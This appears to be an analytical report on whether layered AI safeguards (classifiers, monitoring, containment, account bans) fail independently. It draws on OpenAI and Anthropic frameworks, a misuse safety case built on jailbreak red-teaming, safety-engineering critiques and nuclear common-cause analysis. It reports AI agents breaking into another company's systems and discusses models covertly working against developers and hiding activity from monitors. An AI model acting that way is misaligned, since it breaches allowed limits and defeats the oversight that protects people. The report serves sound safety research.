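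AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 is clearly better than its predecessor, but that its safeguard sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is right, and it matters for crediting independence between safeguards. If nobody has fixed how low the residual risk must be, or how sure the company must be of it, a reviewer can't tell whether an optimistic assumption about independence would change the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes account of the baseline risk from other developers' models, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

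Version 2 set no standard for safeguards at "Critical", the most dangerous level of capability, and OpenAI said it would halt further development of models at that level until it had specified one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and says that it requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has since moved towards safety documentation in which the independence of safeguards would be hard to ignore. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It is still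 working on a framework for them.

OpenAI has also begun to use "defence in depth" more widely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the term to the whole life of a model: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. These measures protect different stages, so a sandbox used in training, for example, does not count as a safeguard against misuse after release.

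### Why the isolation rule doesn't establish independence

OpenAI made its most specific statement about layers in August 2026, after some of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced tighter isolation for the environments where it trains and tests models. It designed the new network controls so that "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service" would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. A workload here is a job running on OpenAI's computers, such as a training run or an evaluation.

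This is a no-single-failure rule. An engineer can check a design against it by supposing that an attacker controls each component in turn and asking whether a barrier still stands between the attacker and the internet. The design passes if a barrier remains in every case. The engineer doesn't need to know how likely any failure is, or how likely the next barrier is to fail once the first has failed.

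Independence depends on that last probability. Suppose an attacker can breach each of two barriers in 1% of attempts. The attacker gets through both in one attempt in 10,000 if the barriers' flaws are unrelated, but in one attempt in 100 if they share the same flaw. Both designs satisfy the rule, because breaching one barrier leaves the other in place.

The rule is still useful because it covers supporting services, an important kind of shared component. A design would fail the check if taking over one login service opened two barriers. OpenAI also reports removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, which are access rights that remain active when nobody needs them. These steps provide some evidence of architectural independence, but they don't show whether separate barriers contain the same flaw, or whether a capable model that gets through one barrier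 will be better able to get through the next.

OpenAI's announcement describes monitoring, alignment and security measures as "three reinforcing safeguards". These seem more diverse than a pair of classifiers, because alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, monitoring detects attempts, and security limits what they can affect. But OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and sees this as a way for safeguards to keep pace with capabilities. The announcement doesn't discuss the possibility that the attacking and defending models might have a common origin and therefore share some blind spots.

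Extra stages in the monitoring system don't necessarily add extra layers. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity run continuously and pass potential concerns to more powerful automated investigators. Later stages of this kind mainly reduce false alarms and can't recover a case that the detectors never passed on. Suppose the detectors miss 10% of harmful activity and the investigators wrongly dismiss 10% of what reaches them. The system then misses 19% of harmful activity, not the 1% found by multiplying the two miss rates. Multiplying them applies when any one layer can stop a harmful case, but here both stages must work.

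The evidence OpenAI describes comes mainly from testing. It red-teamed its research environments during a two-week pause in some training, and it is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously mount simulated attacks. If those attacks run through the whole environment, they could show how often an attacker who breaches one control also breaches the next. OpenAI hasn't said it will measure or publish this.

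### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's came first and second. The study, done at SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

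Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with supporting quotations and reasons. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two other researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

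The two areas that matter most for layered safeguards are risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves, and risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether safeguards are good enough. Selected scores were:

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 28% |
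| Meta | 21% | 20% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 13% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 17% |

Risk analysis was the weakest area across the industry. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in this area. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. None published probabilities for the routes to harm it had identified.

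These gaps make it difficult to assign credit even when test results are good. Under the researchers' benchmark, a company should set a maximum acceptable risk, choose measurable indicators of how well its safeguards work, and use risk modelling to justify its claim that meeting those indicators keeps the remaining risk below the maximum. For a stack, that justification would have to include the joint miss rate. A company that hasn't set a maximum has nothing to compare that rate with, so it can't tell whether a second layer needs to reduce risk twofold or a hundredfold.

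Google DeepMind, which also invokes defence in depth, lost marks for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", though its framework was the only one to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested. Meta scored slightly higher overall, largely because it made more explicit commitments to risk modelling and to monitoring its systems after release. Another assessment the researchers cite, which covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on whether graders count companies' commitments or their actions.

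The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The scores rest on judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the AI company that came third. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, so its marks don't carry over to version 3.4. Most importantly, they assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the promised process is any good. A company could earn a high mark for promising to test its safeguards even if it tested each one alone and multiplied the results. Low marks are therefore better evidence that a framework has a gap than high marks are that it has none.

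### What the law adds

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the accompanying Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

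OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both regimes, so it shows how one leading developer understands its duties. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters, applying to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties.

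Under the newer document, OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is "within acceptable levels" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is higher, OpenAI must add safeguards before deployment. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

A regulator could ask for a lot under those headings. If the justification depends on two layers catching different cases, evidence that they miss the same ones would be an obvious condition under which it fails. A safety margin could also allow for unmeasured correlation between the layers. But OpenAI's example of a margin concerns capability. It has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a sensible precaution in deciding when a model needs safeguards, but it provides no margin if the safeguards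 work less well together than separate tests suggested.

In describing its security, OpenAI refers to "layered controls" that address network, device and personnel risks, but here again the layers may not all cover the same attacks. A control on staff and a control on networks may reinforce each other against an attack that needs both a corrupt employee and a network connection, but if the attack needs only one of these, the other control may not apply.

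OpenAI doesn't present evidence of independence in this document or promise to gather any. It evidently doesn't read the California law or the EU code as requiring such evidence. A regulator might disagree, since a written justification that relies on several layers seems incomplete if it doesn't cover their joint failures. But the regulator would be interpreting a general duty to justify the remaining risk, and OpenAI's account of its obligations lists no specific duty to test for independence.

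The California law may even discourage developers from promising such tests. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that promised to measure how often its layers fail together could be fined for not doing so, while a violation would be harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The same penalties should make developers more careful to keep the promises they do make. A regulator that wants this evidence would therefore do better to require it of every developer than to wait for one to volunteer it.

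Legal and political pressure has already led to more outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The organisations' separation from OpenAI makes their findings more credible, but it does not affect whether OpenAI's safeguards fail independently of one another.

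In one of the planned assessments, Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it. Alignment training would already have failed in any such case, so the detection rate could show how much protection the remaining safeguards add when that happens.

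## How published safety cases combine layers

A safety case has to reach a conclusion about risk, so it must specify how its layers relate more precisely than the frameworks do. There are four ways to draw one conclusion from several layers, and each makes a different assumption about independence.

| Method | Example | What it assumes about independence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply miss rates | One layer misses 1% of cases and another 10%, so both miss 0.1% | The misses are statistically independent, unless testers measured the second rate on cases the first layer missed |
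| Add the effort each layer costs an attacker | One layer takes 60 hours to beat and another 40, so the pair takes 100 | Work, tools and skill that beat one layer don't help against the other |
| Test the assembled stack | Red-teamers got past every layer in 2% of attempts | Nothing about the layers, but the test must resemble real attacks on the deployed stack |
| Argue that any one layer would suffice | Users can't extract dangerous help, and monitoring would stop them in time if they could | Nothing if the reviewer relies on the best single argument, but unrelated errors if having several arguments makes the reviewer more confident |

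Multiplying the layers' miss rates works best on a fixed set of cases. A miss rate is less informative against an adaptive attacker, who will try another prompt when one fails. A stack that blocks 99% of prompts may delay a patient attacker by only an afternoon, so the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards is a better measure of protection.

If a safety case argues that any one layer would suffice, a reviewer no longer has to assume that the layers fail independently, but does have to assume that errors in the arguments are independent. This looks like the safest method, but reviewers can easily become overconfident in it. Suppose a reviewer thinks each of two such arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are unrelated, but could be close to 10% if both rest on the work of one red team that overlooked a common type of attack.

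### A worked example of a misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) tests most layers together, then adds the effort that one further layer requires from an attacker. It imagines a developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

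The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It checks users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and classifiers on any jailbreaks found.

The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a chosen type of harm above a set threshold. "Conservative" in the claims below means erring towards too high an estimate of risk. In simplified form, the supporting claims are:

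- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the assistant won't raise the risk that far by that route.
  - The developer will correct the deployment within a month of finding that risk is heading above the threshold.
  - Its safeguard evaluations give a conservative forecast of risk one month ahead. This requires the main red-team evaluation, the estimate of how much time bans cost an attacker, and the model that turns time into risk all to be conservative.
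  - The forecast is below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

None of these claims is that the layers fail independently, and the main evaluation doesn't assume that they do. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers, including paid contractors and members of the public competing for bounties, then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. They can word the requests however they like, tackle them in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give.

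Refusal training, both classifiers and the regular retraining all operate during this test. The test produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many of that person's requests had been fulfilled after a given number of hours. If the same disguise gets a request past the model and both classifiers, the curve rises early, and nobody has to estimate how often the three fail together.

The tested safeguards still have to match the deployed ones. During the test, the developer retrains after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours, so the safeguards adapt faster than they would in deployment. Clymer and colleagues justify this with an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the test overstates how well the safeguards would work in deployment.

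### Adding the cost of account bans

Account banning is the main exception to testing the safeguards together. Repeatedly banning red-teamers would reduce the time they spend looking for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. In the main evaluation, the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores.

A separate red team works out how much time to add by looking for ways around the identity checks that make it hard to open a new account. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't try. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks.

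The design is better than adding two unrelated figures. The main evaluation counts the bans each red-teamer would have received, so a jailbreak that no classifier detects adds none to the count. Red-teamers also have a reason to avoid bans, as real attackers would.

The estimated time to replace a banned account comes from a second red team, which did a different task from the first. Adding this time to the main result assumes separability, meaning that replacing an account takes the same time whoever the attacker is and however they get past the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues claim that the estimate is conservative, citing the second team's competence and motivation and the experts' adjustment for illegal methods, but neither point shows that the two tasks are separable.

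Adding times from separate evaluations can give the wrong result. Suppose half of attackers are good at getting past every kind of safeguard and half are bad at it. The main evaluation accurately measures how long each attacker takes to find a jailbreak. The second red team finds that replacing accounts takes 100 hours on average, and the developer adds 100 hours to every attacker's score.

| Attacker | Finding jailbreaks | Replacing accounts | True total | Developer's estimate |
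|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 120 hours |
| Unskilled | 180 hours | 180 hours | 360 hours | 280 hours |

If every attacker gives up after 100 hours, the developer will conclude that nobody gets through, when half of them do. The average total is 200 hours either way, so checking averages wouldn't reveal the problem. The estimate is wrong for the skilled attackers, who matter most. The same people could plausibly be good at both tasks, since someone who knows where to buy jailbreaks may also know where to buy verified accounts.

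Adding the times together can also overstate how long an attack takes when attackers differ little in skill. Suppose a red-teamer spends 60 hours on jailbreaks and would have received four bans, and the second team needs 15 hours to replace one account. The developer's estimate is 60 + 4 × 15 = 120 hours. An attacker who opened four spare accounts in one batch might need only 24 hours for all of them, for a total of 84 hours.

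The error could go the other way if a ban interrupts a promising line of attack and the attacker has to start again. A developer could check whether this happens by running part of the main evaluation with real bans. An easier fix is to add the time taken by the fastest people on the second team instead of the team's average. In the table's example, that would add 20 hours instead of 100 and give the correct total for the skilled attackers.

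### From hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues convert the attacker's time into risk with what they call an uplift model. It starts from the chance that a novice succeeds after spending a given time with the unprotected assistant. Safeguards delay that success:

chance of success after (t + evasion time) with safeguards = chance of success after t without them

Suppose a novice who makes two harmful requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 50 days using an assistant without safeguards. If getting those 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 10% only after 90 days. The safeguards' value depends on how many would-be attackers would persist that long. Suppose half would continue for 50 days but only a fifth for 90, and that success is possible only at the end. Then 5% of attempts succeed without safeguards and 2% with them.

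The developer multiplies the success rate by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success to get the risk, then subtracts the risk that would exist if it hadn't released the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so good red-team data doesn't by itself make the final figure reliable.

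They list six assumptions, admit that some are false and say that all can be made conservative. One is that each attempt is independent of the others. Publishing a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, would break that assumption by cutting the time every other attacker needs.

The safety case simulates a worst case in which all the safeguards stop working at a chosen moment and the assistant behaves as if it had none. This is a complete common-cause failure, so the simulation gives no credit for having several layers. With the example figures, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use what they learn. The developer has promised to respond within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

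This is probably the strongest part of the case, since the conclusion can hold even if the whole stack fails. But the developer's month begins only when it discovers the problem. In the example, it has about two months to notice the problem and relies on continued red-teaming, bounties and black-market searches to find it. A jailbreak that spreads quietly among attackers could take longer to find, though it would also help fewer of them than assumed in the simulation.

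The approach also works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of case is difficult to make if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle harms that develop too quickly for a developer to respond. For such fast harms, the layers would have to stop the attack when it happens, and joint misses would matter much more.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

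Real developers' documents describe the layers in less detail than this imaginary case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the stricter ASL-3 protections that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. They are meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights.

The protections for these two aims both have to hold, because a thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. If each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be between 1% and 2%. Multiplying the two figures would give one in 10,000, which is the chance that both fail if their failures are independent, but one failure is enough to allow harm.

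The layers against misuse overlap. Under the earlier baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For ASL-3, it added classifiers that block such misuse in real time, and more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempted and successful jailbreaks. For trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, the safety case has to rely on other protections.

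For everyone else, Anthropic's case seems to depend mostly on the real-time classifiers. If a request gets past both the classifiers and the model's refusals, the user receives a harmful answer. One such answer doesn't defeat the case, because Anthropic is mainly concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks" that extract accurate information on most questions in a field.

The safety case is weaker if the offline classifiers miss the same jailbreak as the real-time ones, because the attacker can then keep asking questions until someone discovers the method another way. The offline classifiers may do better because they are more powerful, but both sets check for much the same thing, so a well-disguised jailbreak might evade both.

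When Anthropic explained version 3 of its policy in 2026, it said that implementing the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible. Safeguards can be feasible to implement and still share blind spots. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are the natural place to estimate how often safeguards fail together.

Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's framework allows three claims about malicious users. For biological weapons, the claims about refusals and monitoring both depend on recognising a dangerous request. If a dangerous request looks like ordinary laboratory work to both the model and the monitor, the only remaining claim is that people with access won't misuse the model, which is hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

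OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases before frontier training runs continue addresses a different danger, that the model itself causes harm during training. It covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, which differ from each other more than classifiers in a series do. The effect of losing two of these layers depends on which two.

| Layers that fail together | What the conclusion then depends on |
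|---|---|
| Alignment training and monitoring | Containment, which has to withstand repeated attempts that nobody notices |
| Alignment training and containment | Monitoring, which helps only if someone can stop the run before serious harm |
| Containment and monitoring | Alignment training, because nothing else would stop the model if it tried to cause harm |

The most worrying combination is a failure of both alignment training and monitoring, because one failure can cause the other. A monitor may be good at catching accidents and still miss a model that is trying to hide what it is doing. Its miss rate on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work after alignment training has failed. Containment is less exposed to this problem, since a physical disconnection doesn't depend on what the model intends. But containment usually includes software, and a capable model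 may find flaws in it.

### Objections from safety engineers

Specialists in conventional safety cases have criticized how AI developers use them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, object to multiplying failure rates. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they consider two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and they call it simplistic to multiply these rates to get one failure in 100 million.

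They write that "there is no feasible way to validate failure independence", for much the same reason that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. They also see little reason to expect independence, because hard cases don't seem to become much rarer as engineers examine more of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby still accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable, and they say engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent. That would justify some credit for a second layer, though much less than multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would give.

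They are especially wary of layers that share a source of information. A self-driving car might have a separate safety system that checks each planned movement. If that system uses the main system's picture of the road, and the picture omits a pedestrian, the check will miss the pedestrian too. An AI monitor that sees only an agent's own account of its actions would have the same weakness.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place little trust in AI components and to guard them with simpler, conventionally engineered ones. They worry that the apparent quality of frontier models will encourage developers to build guardrails into the model, when external guardrails would provide more assurance, though still a modest amount. This is good advice for containment, which can use ordinary engineering, but it is harder to follow for misuse, because no simple device can distinguish a vaccine researcher's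 question from a weapon maker's.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, written in late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reported that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. That complaint is now out of date, as Anthropic had already published its four-layer plan by then and OpenAI now regularly writes about defence in depth. Their other main argument, which still applies, is that a diverse second system probably makes the overall system significantly safer but adds less to anyone's confidence that it is safe, because nobody knows how much difference the second system makes in a particular case.

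McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether common-mode failure analysis could help assess the strength of AI guardrails. This analysis looks for cases where systems fail in the same way at the same time. It is routine in "downstream" safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. The paper compares this approach with "upstream" work on general-purpose models.

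They treat it as a promising research question and don't offer a calculation. They suggest looking first at shared training data and shared underlying models, because two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and a safeguard adapted from the same underlying model may inherit its weaknesses. They are particularly doubtful about safety cases in which one AI vouches for another, unless the two are different models with different training data.

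McDermid and colleagues are less convincing on how to count incidents, which Google DeepMind's framework at the time called for some safety cases to keep below a set level. They propose counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, on the grounds that several safeguards would still have to fail before anyone came to harm. But this count would leave out any event that every layer misses, because no safeguard would act.

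Suppose a stack of safeguards faces 1,000 attacks and its first layer catches 900. If the second layer catches 50 of the rest, the developer records the 950 caught attacks as incidents, and 50 attacks succeed. If the two layers share more blind spots and the second catches only 10, the developer records 910 incidents, and 90 attacks succeed. The record looks better in the second case because it shows fewer incidents, although nearly twice as many attacks succeed.

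In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers write safety cases too late in development. They think too many cases justify a finished model by reporting that tests found no unacceptable behaviour. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step in the argument. They also find the hazard analysis inconsistent, for example about how much damage a misaligned model must be able to do before its misalignment counts as a hazard.

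The timing of a safety case matters for layers because shared blind spots come from choices developers make early. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may already have trained two classifiers on the same data. A safety case written that late could reveal the shared blind spots, but fixing them would mean redoing much of the work.

The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues' example. The developer in the example continues red-teaming after release and promises to act on the results, so the case extends beyond the decision to deploy. But it starts from an existing model and set of safeguards, and doesn't address whether the developer could have chosen safeguards with less in common.

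In their own example, Feakins and colleagues suggest reducing the risk that a model helps with weapons through reinforcement learning from human feedback, followed by deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. They present the second method as a way to reduce the risk left by the first. But both methods train the same model, and they don't consider whether it might still fail on the same prompts after both, which careful documentation of each step wouldn't show.

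*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader alternative, a safety case for the whole system in which people use an AI model. It puts the argument about a general-purpose model and its guardrails in one module, and redundancy, diversity, monitoring and human oversight in another. The case can therefore include layers outside the model, such as human review. A reviewer would still have to check for causes of failure that the modules share, since each module could look sound by itself.

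### What a test of the whole stack can settle

The design of Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation suggests a reply to much of this criticism. If red-teamers attack the layers together, the result will already reflect any shared blind spots they find. The developer then doesn't have to claim that the layers are independent, which Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody could prove.

This is a good reply when the purpose is to estimate how much protection the stack gives now. It also requires less testing than a proof of extreme reliability would, because red-teamers can show roughly how many hours an attack takes but can't demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably still object, since they regard red-teaming as suitable for initial exploration but far too little for risks as large as those AI companies describe. Their objection is strongest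 for attacks the red team never thinks of, so the simulated loss of every safeguard is very important to the case.

However, testing all the layers together doesn't show how much credit each one should get. Suppose two stacks each let through 1% of attacks. In one, the classifier misses 1% and the monitor behind it catches nothing. In the other, the classifier and the monitor each miss 10% and fail independently. The test gives the same result for both, but if the classifier stops working, the first stack lets through every attack and the second lets through 10%.

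The result also goes out of date when a developer replaces a layer such as a classifier. The developer can't just substitute the new classifier's miss rate, because testing the assembled stack doesn't measure how the old classifier's misses overlapped with those of the other layers, so it has to test the whole stack again. Continuous red-teaming reduces this problem, provided the red team spends enough time on each new version.

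A developer could learn more from the same attacks by recording whether each layer would have caught each one, even after an earlier layer had blocked it. The records would show which attacks the layers missed together and which only one layer caught. They wouldn't show how an attacker would adapt if a layer were removed, so the developer would also need to repeat some of the red-teaming with each layer switched off in turn.

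## How nuclear regulators decide whether a second system counts

US nuclear reviewers assume that similar protection systems will fail together, and they check whether the remaining equipment can keep the reactor safe. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are in digital systems, but that engineers can work out what would happen if one occurred. Reviewers credit a second system only if the applicant can explain why the failure that disables the first is unlikely to disable the second, and show that the second can do the job alone.

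Preckshot set out this method in 1994 in the report NUREG/CR-6303. It grew out of a 1979 review of one Westinghouse protection system, and analysts had since applied the same principles to four other reactor designs. Preckshot calls physical and electrical separation "the beginning, not the end" of concern about common-cause failure, because separate systems can still share signals, design errors, surroundings or human mistakes.

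### Blocks and echelons

The analyst first divides the protection system into blocks, each the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, will credibly not spread to other equipment. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or an industrial controller. The analyst then only has to ask what happens if a whole block produces the wrong output, instead of listing every possible software error, a task Preckshot considers impossible on any relevant human timescale.

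Applicants have an incentive to draw many small blocks, since a failure then appears to disable less. Preckshot limits this by testing whether each block would contain a fault. For physical faults, he looks for distance, electrical isolation, shielding and separate power supplies. Software faults are harder to contain because they can spread between computers through bad data. He asks whether it is physically impossible for a fault in one program to make the other fail. The programs should share no memory, communicate in one direction only, check data before using it and keep working if the network fails.

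Preckshot is sceptical of the claim that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart, since that separation is only as reliable as the operating system. In one of his examples, several circuit cards plug into the same electrical connection, and the analyst treats them as one block, counting a fault on any card as a failure of every card.

The analyst also sorts the equipment into four echelons of defence:

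- **Control system:** runs the reactor day to day and corrects most disturbances before any safety system has to act.
- **Reactor trip system:** shuts the reactor down quickly, mainly by inserting control rods.
- **Engineered safety features actuation system:** starts emergency cooling and other equipment that protects the barriers against a radiation release.
- **Monitoring and indicator system:** gives operators the displays and manual controls they need to step in.

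The operators are the slowest echelon but also the most flexible, since they can respond to events that nobody planned for.

All four echelons rely on sensors, so a fault in a shared sensor can affect more than one of them. A false reading could lead the control system to push the reactor towards an unsafe state and also hide the problem from the trip system, which would then fail to shut the reactor down. Preckshot asks analysts to look for such links and to confirm that interconnections leave at least two of the four echelons unimpaired.

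### Six kinds of diversity

The analyst next decides which blocks are different enough that one can keep working when another fails. Preckshot compares them on six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each kind by how much they help.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference | Least effective difference listed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different companies do the design | Different people test, install or certify |
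| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A different arrangement of components |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | Different programming languages |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and adding boron | Different response times |
| Signal | Different quantities measured through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | The same quantity measured by a second set of similar sensors |
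| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |

The rankings place two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above one design built by two manufacturers. A change of programming language counts for little, because modern languages offer much the same features and have little effect on a program's logic.

Human diversity is the hardest of the six to assess. Preckshot thinks a change of management matters more than a change of programmers, since managers control the resources and the working culture. He also warns against confusing diversity with quality. A company with little experience of reactor protection may well produce a different system, but it may also make basic mistakes that an experienced company would avoid.

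Preckshot doesn't set a pass mark. He gives examples of combinations that would probably be enough:

- An analogue system easily counts as diverse from a digital one.
- Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers count if their software also differs, or if they differ in both function and signals.
- Two digital systems from the same developer on similar equipment probably need different software, plus a difference in either function or signals.

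The applicant has to document why the combination it relies on is enough. Diversity can't make up for a lack of independence. If two very different systems depend on the same component, the analyst assumes that both fail when that component does.

These judgements can be generous. In the sample analyses, Preckshot concludes that two subsystems with different inputs and logic have no common failure mode, because their programs will presumably differ in timing and logic. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to be wary of this assumption, but it doesn't test it directly, because all their programs received the same inputs. Preckshot also leaves out the shared operating system as a separate cause of failure because it is simple, and notes that this would not be valid for a complex operating system that runs many tasks at once.

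### Assuming the common failure

The analyst takes each group of similar blocks in turn and assumes that every copy fails at once. Reactor protection systems usually have several redundant divisions, often four, that do the same job in parallel. If four divisions contain identical computers, the analyst assumes that all four computers fail.

Analysts also assume that each failed block sends whatever credible signal would do the most harm. They assume that a timer meant to detect a dead computer behaves as if the computer were healthy, that self-checking software finds only the malfunctions its designers anticipated, and that the fault stays hidden until an accident exposes it. All the other blocks are assumed to respond correctly to the signals they receive, including false ones.

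The analyst repeats this for each of the 20 or 30 events in the plant's accident analysis and compares the outcome with fixed limits. For events that operators should expect during the plant's life, such as losing outside power, the radiation dose must stay below 10% of the regulatory limit, and the boundary that holds the reactor coolant must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment must hold as well.

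The NRC considers common-cause failures of digital systems too unlikely to include among the events a plant must be built to withstand. It therefore lets the applicant analyze these failures using realistic assumptions about the rest of the plant, rather than the pessimistic ones used in an ordinary accident analysis.

The analyst makes a yes-or-no judgement, treating blocks as identical unless the chance of a common failure is acceptably low. The applicant does not have to estimate that probability. Preckshot rules out multiplying the failure probabilities of blocks treated as identical. The beta factor and the formula for two layers, by contrast, both need a number for how much the failures overlap.

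A second copy of a block earns no credit against a failure that affects both copies, however reliable each one is, but a block judged diverse earns full credit because the NRC lets reviewers assume that it works as designed. This is more generous than assuming statistical independence, under which the diverse block would still sometimes fail by chance. Redundancy within the diverse system reduces the risk of a chance failure, but the analysis doesn't measure that risk.

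### A reactor-trip example

This example simplifies a design that Preckshot analyses and uses invented timings. The protection system has four identical divisions. In each, computer A monitors pressure and computer B monitors neutron flux, using different programs. Either can signal computer C to shut down the reactor. Operators also have a manual switch that acts on the control rods without going through C.

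The reviewer accepts that A, B and C are diverse from one another, but the four copies of each are identical. The event is a control fault that pulls control rods out of the reactor, which raises both neutron flux and pressure. A simulation shows that the reactor must shut down within two minutes to stay within the limits. Operators would need ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and act.

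| Computer that fails in all four divisions | What can still shut the reactor down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B detects the rise in neutron flux and C orders the shutdown | Within limits |
| B | A detects the rise in pressure and C orders the shutdown | Within limits, if pressure rises soon enough |
| C | The manual switch, after ten minutes | Limits exceeded |

The design has eight computers that monitor the reactor for signs of danger, but all of them rely on C. Adding a fifth copy of C wouldn't help, nor would evidence that C fails only once in a million demands. The applicant could instead add a simple analogue circuit with its own sensor that shuts down the reactor without using C. The circuit could be less sophisticated than the main system, provided it was reliable enough and acted within two minutes.

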